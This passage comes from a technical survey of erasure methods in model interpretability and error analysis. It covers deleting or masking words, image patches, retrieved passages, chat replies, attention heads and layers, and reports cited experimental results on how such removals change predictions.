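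If erasing input biases a classifier towards one class, this bias could make an erasure look helpful or hide its benefit, depending on the gold label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that shifts towards "healthy" when parts of the image are blacked out, even if the tumor remains visible. If that classifier mistook a healthy scan for one with a tumor, blacking out any of many different regions might correct the mistake, and each region would look like the cause.

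One remedy leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw scores on erased inputs. It multiplies the scores by one set of learned numbers and adds a second set, with both sets depending on how much was erased. On chest X-rays, this cut a measure of the shift in predicted classes from 0.170 to 0.009, where zero means no shift. Filling the erased areas with the average pixel value gave 0.097 and retraining on erased images gave 0.027, though retraining did best on brain scans.

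Error analysts should be careful with this correction, because Sridhar and colleagues fit it to reproduce the network's own prediction on the full input. When that prediction is wrong, the correction is fit to a wrong answer and could hide some real benefits. Fitting it to gold labels would avoid this.

### Three ways to erase "bonehead"

The choice of blank also determines what an erasure measures:

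| Method | Text the network receives | What the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the smartest comedy of the summer" | How the network classifies a shorter review without the word |
| Mask token | "the smartest ___ comedy of the summer" | How it classifies a review in which one word is hidden |
| Likely substitute | "the smartest romantic comedy of the summer" | How it classifies a review in which the critic chose a different word |

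The published score of −0.82 is an answer to only the first question. With a mask token, the result depends on what the network learned to do with that token, if it learned anything. With a substitute word, the text is normal English, but the new word adds its own meaning. "The smartest romantic comedy" is about a different kind of film, and "the smartest brilliant comedy" adds praise. A rise in the probability of "very positive" could then come from the added praise rather than from removing the insult.

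*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* discusses a related distinction.

That 2026 paper cites a proof that intervening on features and conditioning on them can give different importance scores. Intervening means setting features without regard to the rest of the input, while conditioning means choosing values that fit the rest. Deleting features or replacing them with mask tokens is closer to intervening, and replacing them with likely substitutes is a form of conditioning.

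### Averaging over likely words

A single substitute would make the result depend on the analyst's choice, so Kim and colleagues average over many, a method they call input marginalization:

1. Hide one word and have BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, give a probability for every word that could go there.
2. Put each candidate into the text and run the classifier.
3. Average the classifier's probabilities for the target class, giving likelier candidates more weight.
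4. Compare this average with the classifier's probability for the original text.

In "It's also, clearly, great fun", BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 as a replacement for the second comma, and substituting it lowers the classifier's output only from 0.979 to 0.977. Substituting "not" lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT gives it a probability of only 0.002, so it has little effect on the weighted average. BERT has 30,522 candidates for each position. Ignoring those with a probability below 0.00001 left an average of 791 and gave almost identical scores, but this still requires hundreds of classifier runs per word, while deletion requires one.

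On film reviews, words that people had rated neutral had an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding token. Kim and colleagues also used the method to examine a mistake made by two classifiers, which both labeled "if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure" as negative. In both, "failure" strongly supported the wrong class. This looks like the same kind of misreading as "bonehead".

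Harbecke and Alt proposed nearly the same method, sampling 100 words from BERT for each position. One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" has little effect, presumably because "condescending" is enough to make the review negative. But replacing "forced" with "warm" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.0007, while replacing it with "cold" keeps the probability close to 1. So "forced" has low importance by deletion and high importance by substitution. Both results are accurate, because the network still classifies the review as negative without "forced" but would change its answer if the review opened with praise.

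Across whole datasets, their scores correlated only moderately with those from deletion, at 0.60 for inference, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The last figure is unsurprising, since deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical and so changes the correct answer. The correlations show that the methods differ, but not which is better.

### The case against substitutes

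Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in averaging a classifier's output over substitutes for the erased word in *Double Trouble*. The substitutes usually include the original word, which dominates the average if BERT can easily guess it. In "a good stepping stone for director sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the average is nearly the same as the original output however much the classifier relies on the word.

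Suppose the gold label's probability is 0.10 with a misleading word in place and would be 0.66 with any substitute. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.01, the average is 0.65 and the score is −0.82. If BERT gives it 0.98, the average is 0.11 and the score shrinks to −0.05, even though the classifier and the word's effect on it are the same. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49 to 65 percent of the time in the three datasets Pham and colleagues studied, so this shrinkage could hide many misleading words.

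They also showed that the evidence for the method was partly circular. Kim and colleagues had tested it by replacing the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measuring how fast the classifier's confidence fell. On film reviews, the winner depends on how the test removes words (lower is better):

| Test | Averaging over substitutes | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replace top words with BERT's suggestions | 0.492 | 0.507 |
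| Delete top words | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Deletion and averaging each do best when the test erases words the same way the method does. In a fairer test, the top-scoring 10 percent of words were removed from all the reviews, and new classifiers were trained on what was left. Accuracy fell from 92.6 percent to 74.6 percent with words chosen by deletion and to 76.2 percent with words chosen by averaging, so the words chosen by deletion were slightly more useful. The differences were not statistically significant when more words were removed or when words were replaced instead.

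Pham and colleagues argue that replacing a word with a realistic substitute has little benefit over deleting it, because deleting one word lowers accuracy only slightly. The drop was 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on inference and 1.1 on questions about long passages. Hiding about half the words, as LIME does, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. In that case, filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions did improve the explanations in the retraining test.

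This is good evidence that single deletions rarely make a classifier fail completely. It is weaker evidence against false benefits, because flattening can change the log loss a lot without changing the predicted class, and so without changing accuracy.

### Training on erased inputs

Another remedy is to include erased texts in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, first restate the objection that a network's output on an erased text may depend on factors unrelated to what the network learned from its data. They point out that, for one trained network, the cause of the change in output is clear, since the analyst replaced a word.

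They give the example of a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token produces an input the classifier never saw in training. Its output then depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and so does the erased word's importance score. Most people would expect that score to reflect what the network had learned about words.

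They compared five ways to erase words, using BERT and the similar network RoBERTa on inference and film reviews. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell, treating a smaller fall as a sign of a less disruptive blank:

- A mask token and attention masking, which stops the network from attending to the erased words, were the two best methods.
- Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking in RoBERTa on film reviews.
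- Setting word vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than a mask token in BERT on film reviews.
- Averaging over likely substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The poor result for substitutes may be due more to the test than to how odd the texts were. When half the words are missing, a language model can fill the gaps with fluent text that means something else, so the classifier's changed answer may be correct.

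Hase and colleagues then trained new networks on each text together with a copy that kept only 5 to 50 percent of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points on full texts but rose by up to 22.9 points on erased texts, and the choice of blank now made almost no difference.

Erasing important words also had less effect in the retrained networks. In one question-answering dataset, removing the best set of words a random search found lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary networks and 32 points in retrained ones. The paper attributes the larger effect in ordinary networks to the oddness of inputs with words removed. Retraining could also have taught the networks to use several cues at once, which would make any one set of words less important.

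Retraining the network on shortened texts has two drawbacks for error analysis. The retrained network may make different mistakes from the one the analyst wants to understand. Each shortened copy also keeps its original gold label, even if the erased words were what justified it. The network therefore learns to label a review "very positive" when the words that made it so are gone, and its output on erased texts partly reflects how common each label is among similar shortened texts.

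*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes the strictest position.

This 2026 paper counts an importance score as valid only if the model was trained on inputs erased in the same way as those used to compute the score. By that standard, most published erasure results are invalid, including the 2016 word lists, although the networks that produced those lists were trained on phrases as well as full sentences.

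### Choosing a replacement value today

The advice to use mask tokens does not apply to most current language models, which predict the next word and were never trained to fill in blanks. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20 percent of words that an explanation ranked highest, erased the rest, and checked whether this preserved the prediction better than keeping 50 random selections of the same size. In GPT-2, explanations based on attention beat 60 percent of random selections when the other words were deleted, but only 13 percent when those words were replaced with a padding token or a token for unknown words. They conclude that such tokens make the output of these models degenerate. The comparison used only 100 film reviews, but it fits earlier evidence that blanks work best when a network was trained with them, including the subtraction task in which using zeros made erasure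 unreliable.

The main experiment compared deleting words with replacing them with words from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out replacements that hint at a label. Across 28 combinations of seven language models and four datasets, switching methods changed the conclusion about attention-based explanations in 5. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on inference, where the explanation scored higher than 86 percent of random selections under deletion and 43 percent under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both methods gave about 77 percent. Deletion tended to give higher percentages on short texts, while replacement usually gave higher ones on long reviews.

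Basu and Chakraborty recommend erasing words in at least two ways and comparing each result with the result of erasing random words. Their experiments erased most of each text, so the differences are probably smaller when only one word is erased, but the advice still suits error analysis. Scoring every word in a sentence already provides the comparison with random words. If deleting "the" or "of" raises the gold label's score as much as deleting "bonehead" does, the increase more likely comes from the gap left in the text than from the loss of "bonehead".

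Researchers haven't settled on one replacement for erased input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words in questions about images with the padding token and blurs parts of the image, while *DMDIntel* (2026) overwrites influential words with whitespace. For BERT and similar networks, a mask token or attention masking is still a reasonable default when retraining isn't possible. For models that predict the next word, deleting words and also testing a few neutral substitutes is safer than using a special token. A person should read the substitutes before trusting an apparent benefit from erasure, because a substitute can change the correct label.

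## Surveys that remove image patches or prompt passages

A vision transformer can process an image with a piece missing, so an analyst doesn't have to choose a replacement value. The version that Kang and colleagues studied cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid and turns each of the 196 patches into a vector. It processes these vectors as a list, much as a language model processes a list of words, so the analyst can remove one and run the network on the other 195. A convolutional network slides its filters over a continuous grid, so the analyst has to fill the hole with something.

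Kang and colleagues show eight images with parts missing. The transformers still recognized all of them, but a convolutional network that received masked pixels classified a panda as a soccer ball and a hen as a spotlight. Dropping a patch probably reduces the problem of unusual inputs without eliminating it, because a list of 195 patches is still slightly unusual for a network trained on complete images.

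### Influence outside and inside the object

The influence of a patch is the gold label's probability on the full image minus its probability without that patch, so a positive value means that removal hurts. Kang and colleagues compare these values outside and inside the bounding box, a rectangle that people have drawn around the object:

- The Average Token Spuriosity Index is the average influence of the patches outside the box, divided by the average inside it.
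- The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index is the largest influence outside the box, divided by the largest inside it.

If removing a patch of watermark lowers the probability by 0.09 and removing the most important patch of the object lowers it by 0.06, the maximum index is 1.5. Kang and colleagues treat any value above 1 as a sign of spurious features. But drops of 0.0009 and 0.0006 would also give 1.5, so a high index doesn't mean that the surroundings matter much. On correctly classified images, masking even the most influential patch lowered the gold label's probability by an average of only 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the network.

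The survey covers the 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Kang and colleagues left out 11,221 images in which the box covered more than 160 patches. They tested three networks with the same design but different training. One learned from labels. The other two first learned from unlabeled images, DINO by training a student network to match a teacher network and MAE by reconstructing missing parts of images. These are the average results:

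| Index | Images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 26,317 that all three networks got right | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum | 12,458 that at least one got wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average | All three right | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average | At least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO had the lowest values throughout, so training affects how much a network relies on an object's surroundings. Kang and colleagues also conclude that misclassified images contain more spurious features, but their figures only partly support this. The average index is lower on the harder images for two of the three networks. The maximum index is higher mainly because of small objects. In the supervised network, it rises on the harder images from 0.88 to 1.63 for boxes of up to 40 patches but falls from 0.51 to 0.39 for boxes of 121 to 160. The harder images also include many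 that a given network classified correctly, because an image counted as harder if any of the three networks misclassified it.

### When a bounding box is a poor guide

Among the images that all three networks got right, the classes space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the highest maximum index in every network. Their averages ranged from 2.56 to 4.99. Whether these are shortcuts is debatable. People also recognize a space bar by the keyboard around it, and a ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, so a player at a table is good evidence that the small white dot is a ball.

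Watermarks are a clearer case because they are irrelevant to the class. Kang and colleagues found images in which the most influential patches lay on a watermark instead of the object.

The boxes are inconsistent. The box covers a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and the whole field in another. Nearly identical pictures of keyboards are labeled "space bar" or "typewriter keyboard", so the same keys can be outside the box in one picture and inside it in the next. A watermark printed across the object also counts as part of the object, so a classifier's reliance on the watermark can go unnoticed.

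Kang and colleagues repeated the calculation on 12,419 images with more precise outlines that follow the object's shape, and most values changed by less than 0.05. In another check, they added noise to either the object or its surroundings in 4,375 images and compared the effects. In 60 to 80 percent of images, this method and patch removal agreed on whether the ratio was above 1. They acknowledge that they haven't validated the indices against known spurious features.

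They also trained the three networks to classify invasive breast masses in mammograms, then compared influence inside and outside the breast. In the high-scoring examples, influential patches lay outside the breast, such as in the fatty tissue of the chest. This looks more like a shortcut than the keyboard does, but the researchers show selected images and don't estimate how common the problem is. The indices count the whole breast as relevant, so they would also miss a network that relied on the wrong part of it.

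### Harm on correct answers, benefit on mistakes

Kang and colleagues mainly analyze correctly classified images, looking for patches outside the object whose removal hurts the prediction. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky instead explained mistakes by looking for erasures that improved the prediction.

A search for harm can find a shortcut, such as a watermark that helps a network classify photographs from one website, before it causes any errors. A search for benefit would miss that watermark, but it can find misleading details inside the object, such as markings that make one breed of dog look like another. The search for benefit needs a gold label but no bounding box.

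The two indices are poorly suited to finding patches whose removal would help the network, even outside the box. A background patch that misleads the network has negative influence, which lowers the average outside the box and makes the network seem to rely less on the background. Such a patch normally has no effect on the maximum index. Analysts could use the same measurements for error analysis by looking for the patches with the most negative influence in images the network misclassifies.

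### The best of 324 crops

In an older experiment, *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how often cropping an image corrects a mistake. They resized each ImageNet photograph to 36 sizes and took a crop at nine positions in each. They counted a photograph as correctly classified if the network got at least one of the 324 crops right. By this measure, the accuracy of one vision transformer rose from 82.6 to 98.9 percent, which removes about 94 percent of its mistakes. The accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, rose from 61.8 to 93.5 percent.

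These figures are upper bounds, because finding the best crop requires knowing the label. The word lists have the same selection effect. A network that guessed a different class for each crop would score 32.4 percent. The real networks did far better, but random guessing is a weak baseline. When a network is wrong, the gold label often ranks second or third, and a small change to the image may move it to first.

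Cropping removes the surroundings, but it also changes the object's size and position. Some of the 324 versions shrink the whole picture and add a black border, which removes nothing. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how many mistakes the surroundings caused.

A fairer test applies one rule to every image without using the label. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for image classifiers, Taesiri and colleagues raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 0.09 to 14.58 percent by enlarging every image and keeping the center. Choosing the best of the 324 crops for each image gave 66.7 percent, so most of the larger gain depended on knowing the label or on varying the crop between images.

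### Removing a misleading hint

With language models, an analyst can remove whole sentences or passages from a prompt. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this input ablation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a hint to multiple-choice exam questions, naming one of the four options at random, and checked whether removing the hint changed the model's answer.

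For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the hint stated an answer, and removing it changed the model's choice on 929 of 1,395 test questions. For a version of Llama 3.1, the hint gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", and removing it still changed the model's choice on 518 of 1,395. The researchers chose the wording to get plenty of both changed and unchanged choices, so these shares don't measure how suggestible the models normally are.

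The counts include all changed answers, even those that went from right to wrong. A random hint names the correct option a quarter of the time, and removing it could then make a right answer wrong. The test would be an unusually clean form of error analysis if it used only wrong hints and counted only switches from a wrong answer to the gold answer. A random hint contains no information about the question, so the gold label remains valid, and removing the hint leaves an ordinary exam question with no gap in the text. But following a hint isn't always a fault, because people who offer one usually want the model to use it.

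Asking the model whether the hint mattered is much less reliable than removing the hint. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B predicted a changed answer in only 8.6 percent of cases. After training on the results of many such removals, it correctly predicted both whether its answer would change and what the new answer would be in 83.4 percent of cases.

### Removing passages from a search

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scores each passage by the log loss of the correct answer without the passage minus the log loss with it, which is the plain difference S′ − S.

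For each question they retrieved ten 100-word passages from Wikipedia, scored them one at a time and kept only those with positive scores. The figures below are percentages correct for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on Natural Questions, which are general factual questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods:

| Passages in the prompt | Natural Questions, Llama | Natural Questions, Qwen | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen |
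|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 14.9 | 30.1 | 27.0 |
| All retrieved | 37.0 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 23.3 |
| Positive scores, using the gold answer | 45.8 | 50.6 | 32.1 | 28.6 |
| Positive scores, as predicted by another network | 42.5 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 28.8 |

The third row has the same weakness as the best crop, since it uses the gold answer to choose which passages to keep. For the fourth row, Deng and colleagues avoided this by training a small network to predict the scores from the question and the passages alone. On Natural Questions, the network kept roughly two-thirds of the gain, so choosing passages with the gold answer can't explain most of the improvement.

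On TruthfulQA, both models did better with no passages than with all of them. That comparison involves no selection, but the test has only 408 questions, so the differences amount to about 12 and 15 answers.

Most individual passages made little difference. With Llama on Natural Questions, 78 percent scored between −0.1 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. About half the passages had positive scores, so the rule removed around five of the ten, many of which had probably done no noticeable harm.

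Other researchers have added passages instead of removing them. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that adding a strongly distracting passage to a prompt that already contained the right one lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 6 to 11 points. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, found that documents without the answer cut scores by 30 to 40 percent compared with no documents. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10 percent, which suggests that the model could learn to ignore them.

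### Shorter prompts

Removing a passage also shortens the prompt, which can help even if the passage wasn't misleading. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes a test in which two models could attend only to the evidence and the question, separated by masked text. With 30,000 masked tokens, performance still fell by at least 7.9 percent. Deleting a long passage may therefore help because it brings the evidence closer to the question.

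The choice of what to delete matters much more. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, used puzzles that hide a few simple facts, such as who went to which room, among text from books. He cut each prompt to a quarter of its length in two ways, either by removing only book text or by removing the middle of the prompt regardless of what it contained. These are the shares of 240 puzzles that each model solved:

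| Model | Full prompt | Book text cut | Middle cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

Cutting the middle preserved all the facts in fewer than 1 percent of puzzles. Cutting only book text gave a statistically significant gain for Haiku and Sonnet. Arjmandi says the larger models had no room to improve, but Opus still failed more than a quarter of the puzzles. Most of its remaining mistakes probably had another cause, since removing so much of the irrelevant text didn't fix them.

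It isn't always obvious which text is irrelevant. In another test, models had to repeat a particular reply from a long conversation. Arjmandi kept the relevant request and reply and deleted other parts, but Sonnet's score fell by 0.11. He suggests that the deleted turns contained context the model needed.

### Removing a model's own replies

A chatbot's earlier replies can also cause errors in its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later for code using a different method, t-SNE. The model reused a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

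The benefits are not usually this clear. Across four models and many real conversations, removing all earlier replies slightly lowered the quality of the next one, as judged by another language model. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping it in full.

The effect of removing a model's replies depends on whether they contain information still required for the task. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports tests in which users revealed a problem piece by piece, so that their own messages eventually contained everything required. A second model summarized the task from those messages, and the summary replaced much of the conversation. Accuracy on coding problems rose from 15.8 to 64.4 percent, though the researchers had selected the problems for difficulty, which may exaggerate the gain. In a customer-service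 test that required software tools, deleting all of a model's earlier messages cut every model's success rate to zero, because only those messages contained the tools' results.

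## Removing attention heads and layers from a trained network

An analyst can switch off part of the network instead of changing the input. In a transformer, that part is usually an attention head or a whole layer. For each token, a head computes attention weights by comparing the token with every token it can attend to, then uses the weights to average information from those tokens. It adds the result to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that later layers use and add to. A layer contains several heads that work in parallel, followed by a small network called an MLP that processes each token separately.

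Two common ways to disable a head are to set its output to zero and to make its attention uniform. Setting the output to zero removes everything the head would have added. Making its attention uniform gives each of the L tokens in a text a weight of 1/L, so the head still passes on an average of the text but can't pick out particular tokens. For models that see only the text so far, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) divides the weight equally among the tokens up to the current one. Later layers may never have received a zero or a plain average from that head in training, so both methods, like word deletion, have the problem of unusual inputs.

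### Early results on translation and BERT

The first reports that removing parts of a transformer can improve it date from 2019. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model and measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The full model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, changed the score significantly when removed. Four of those 8 removals raised it, by 0.15 to 0.24.

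The threshold for significance was 1 percent, so 96 heads with no effect would produce about one false positive. Four significant gains are more than chance would usually produce. But the table also shows that 71 of the 96 removals raised the score at least slightly, and it is unlikely that three-quarters of the heads were harmful. All 96 comparisons use the same score for the full model. If that model did slightly worse than usual on these sentences, most removals would look like improvements.

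Michel and colleagues warned that their test sets were small and repeated the experiment on a second test set from a different source. The effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two sets, both in the translation model and in BERT. The effects are therefore partly real, although the correlation may come mostly from heads whose removal lowers performance.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, made attention uniform in BERT after fine-tuning it on seven language tasks. In every task, disabling at least one of the 144 heads improved the score. The best single-head gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points, and disabling a whole layer sometimes helped more:

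| Task | Examples in dataset | Score of full model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, whether one text follows from another | 2,700 | 64.6 | +3.2 without the first layer's attention |
| MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases | 5,800 | 82.3 (accuracy), 87.9 (F1) | +1.2 for the best single head |
| STS-B, how similar two sentences are | 8,600 | 82.7 | +0.1 for the best single head |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 130,000 | 84.4 | Down by up to 0.2 with a layer disabled |
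| MNLI, natural language inference | 440,000 | 78.6 | Down by up to 0.2 with a layer disabled |

The largest gain, 3.2 points, is on RTE, the smallest dataset. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so the gain is about nine more correct answers, and it is the best result from 12 layers. If disabling a layer changed whether the model was right on 30 examples, with gains and losses equally likely, the best of 12 such layers would gain about nine correct answers by chance.

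Picking the best result can't fully explain the improvements, because disabling a random head also helped on average in RTE and MRPC. This could happen even if no particular head was harmful. As in the translation experiment, the full model's score may have been low by chance, or BERT may have fitted these small training sets so badly that almost any disturbance helped.

### Erasing single attention weights

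An analyst can also erase individual attention weights, as Serrano and Smith did in their document classifiers. Removing only the largest weight seldom changed a decision, so they removed weights one after another until the decision changed. If a ranking puts the most important items first, few removals should be enough. After each removal they rescaled the remaining weights, because otherwise the document's vector would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training.

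They compared ordering by the attention weights with ordering by gradients, meaning the derivative of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight. Sixteen of their classifiers had an encoder, which mixes information between words before the attention layer. In all sixteen, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by each gradient multiplied by its weight, a form of gradient times input, often worked slightly better than ordering by gradients alone.

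In classifiers without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith think that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over many positions. If so, a large weight on the position of "bonehead" would be weak evidence that the word itself mattered, and erasing that weight would leave much of the word's influence in place.

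These tests were meant to check whether attention explains a classifier's decision, right or wrong. They don't use the gold labels, so they don't show which attention weights led to errors.

### Gains in current language models

More recent experiments choose the heads on one set of examples and measure the gain on another, which removes the advantage of picking the best result. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, did this with three language models of about 3 billion parameters, each with 576 or 672 heads:

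1. Zero each head separately and record the model's accuracy on a discovery set, which usually had 2,000 examples.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal helped most, and try every combination of up to three of them.
3. Take the best combination and test it on new examples.

Accuracy on the new examples rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Task | New examples | SmolLM3 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
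|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 13.1 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 3,270 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 10,042 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 500 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

The largest gain took SmolLM3 from 70.4 to 83.5 percent on arithmetic. Some of the other gains are small, such as 1.6 points on the programming task, which is only eight programs. But if the removals had no effect, the chance of 12 gains out of 12 would be about 1 in 4,000. This is much better evidence than the 2019 results. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether a different discovery set would lead to the same heads.

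They also don't report how much removing random heads would change the scores, and the effect can be large. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) includes a small test on 500 school maths problems. In one model, removing three random early heads, one at a time, changed accuracy by +0.4, −3.2 and +4.6 points. In another, the changes were −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4. The 4.6-point gain from a random head is larger than nine of the 12 gains in the table, though the task and models are different. Three draws per model are too few to support any conclusion. The paper recommends comparing a head with 10 to 20 random ones from similar layers, and checking whether a removal changed the model's reasoning or just the format of its answers. Gains need the same check, because a model that starts writing its answers in the expected format will score higher without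 getting better at arithmetic.

*Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) trains a selector that chooses which attention heads to remove while the model is solving maths problems. The selector outperformed a random choice of heads.

Researchers have reported even larger gains from removing whole layers. *TELL-TALE* (2025) chooses which layers to remove for each task and reports improvements in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The gains were 1.6 percent for Llama 3.1 and 6.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of science questions, and 23 to 51 percent on two sets of maths problems. The choice of layers became stable once the method had more than 500 examples.

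*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing certain single layers sharply lowered scores in maths and programming. This result and that of *TELL-TALE* can both be true, because *On the Limits* removed each layer in turn, whereas *TELL-TALE* searched for the layers whose removal helps. The layers that caused sharp drops also differed between models and tasks, so a search has to start again for each combination of model and task.

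A more serious limit concerns models that reason at length before answering. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) gave two such models between 512 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning. When more than a very few layers were removed, the models lost most of the benefit of the extra tokens. A removal that helps with short answers could therefore make a model worse at long reasoning, which people now often use. Nguyen and colleagues tested SmolLM3 with its reasoning mode switched off.

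### Heads that help elsewhere

Even if removing a head really improves performance, the head may not be faulty. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for a small attention model with three heads that learns two tasks at once. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, an input U is always 1 or −1. U is unrelated to the answer in task A, but the answer in task B includes 2 × U. The model has to multiply U by the same number in both tasks, so training settles on a compromise of 1, and the average squared error is 1 in each task.

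Suppose one head handles only U. Removing it changes the multiplier from 1 to 0. The error in task A falls to 0 and the error in task B rises to 4, so the average error rises from 1 to 2. The original model was the best possible one for the two tasks together, but an analyst who tested only task A would conclude that the head made the model worse.

The analyst would be right in a sense, because the model does use U in task A and shouldn't, but would be wrong to treat the removal as a repair. This can happen only if training puts U in a head of its own, which the proof shows has a probability of 4/9 when the initial weights are small. In real language models, the prompt often identifies the task, so such compromises are less necessary. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains the gains they measured.

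*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7) that mainly makes certain words less likely. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

This head looks harmful on a narrow test from earlier research, which used unfinished sentences about two people. In one, John and Mary visit a shop, Mary hands some milk to someone, and the model has to supply the name "John". Three other heads copy "John" from earlier in the sentence. Head 7 then lowers the score of "John" because it is a predicted word that has already appeared. This doesn't change the model's top choice, but removing the head still makes the correct answer more likely. If the head had reduced the probability of "John" from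 0.90 to 0.80, removing it would have an erasure score of −0.53, even though the model's answer was already correct.

Over a broad sample of web text, the same head lowers the model's average log loss. To test their explanation of the head, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except lowering the probability of words the model is about to copy. This preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

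The head also makes the model less confident, yet removing its direct effect reportedly moves the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. (This is odd, because removing a head that lowers confidence should raise it, but overconfidence is an average over many predictions.) Heads that suppress copied words also appear in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in another family of models.

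Their measurements of individual heads fit the broader picture better. Unlike most heads, which add to the model's overconfidence, this one reduces it. Such a head will look harmful on any test where the model is nearly always right, because lowering its confidence there only raises log loss. The head helps on text where the model's confident guess is wrong, so an analyst should measure a suspect head on a broad range of text as well as on the task.

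### Compensation by later layers

Removing a head or layer also changes what later layers do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's attention output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the raw score of the model's original answer.

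After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributes 10 points to an answer may lower the score by only 3.

Suppressing heads account for part of this compensation. In the "John and Mary" sentences, McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "John", which left the suppressing heads with little to suppress. The resulting drop in suppression explained 39 percent of the compensation.

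Compensation can make a misleading head look harmless. If a later head supplies the same misleading information once the first is removed, the prediction won't improve. Redundant words cause a similar problem, but here the second source may become active only after the removal. Compensation could also make removing a head seem helpful when it isn't, if later layers restored more than the removal took away. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers typically restore less, though this varies between prompts.

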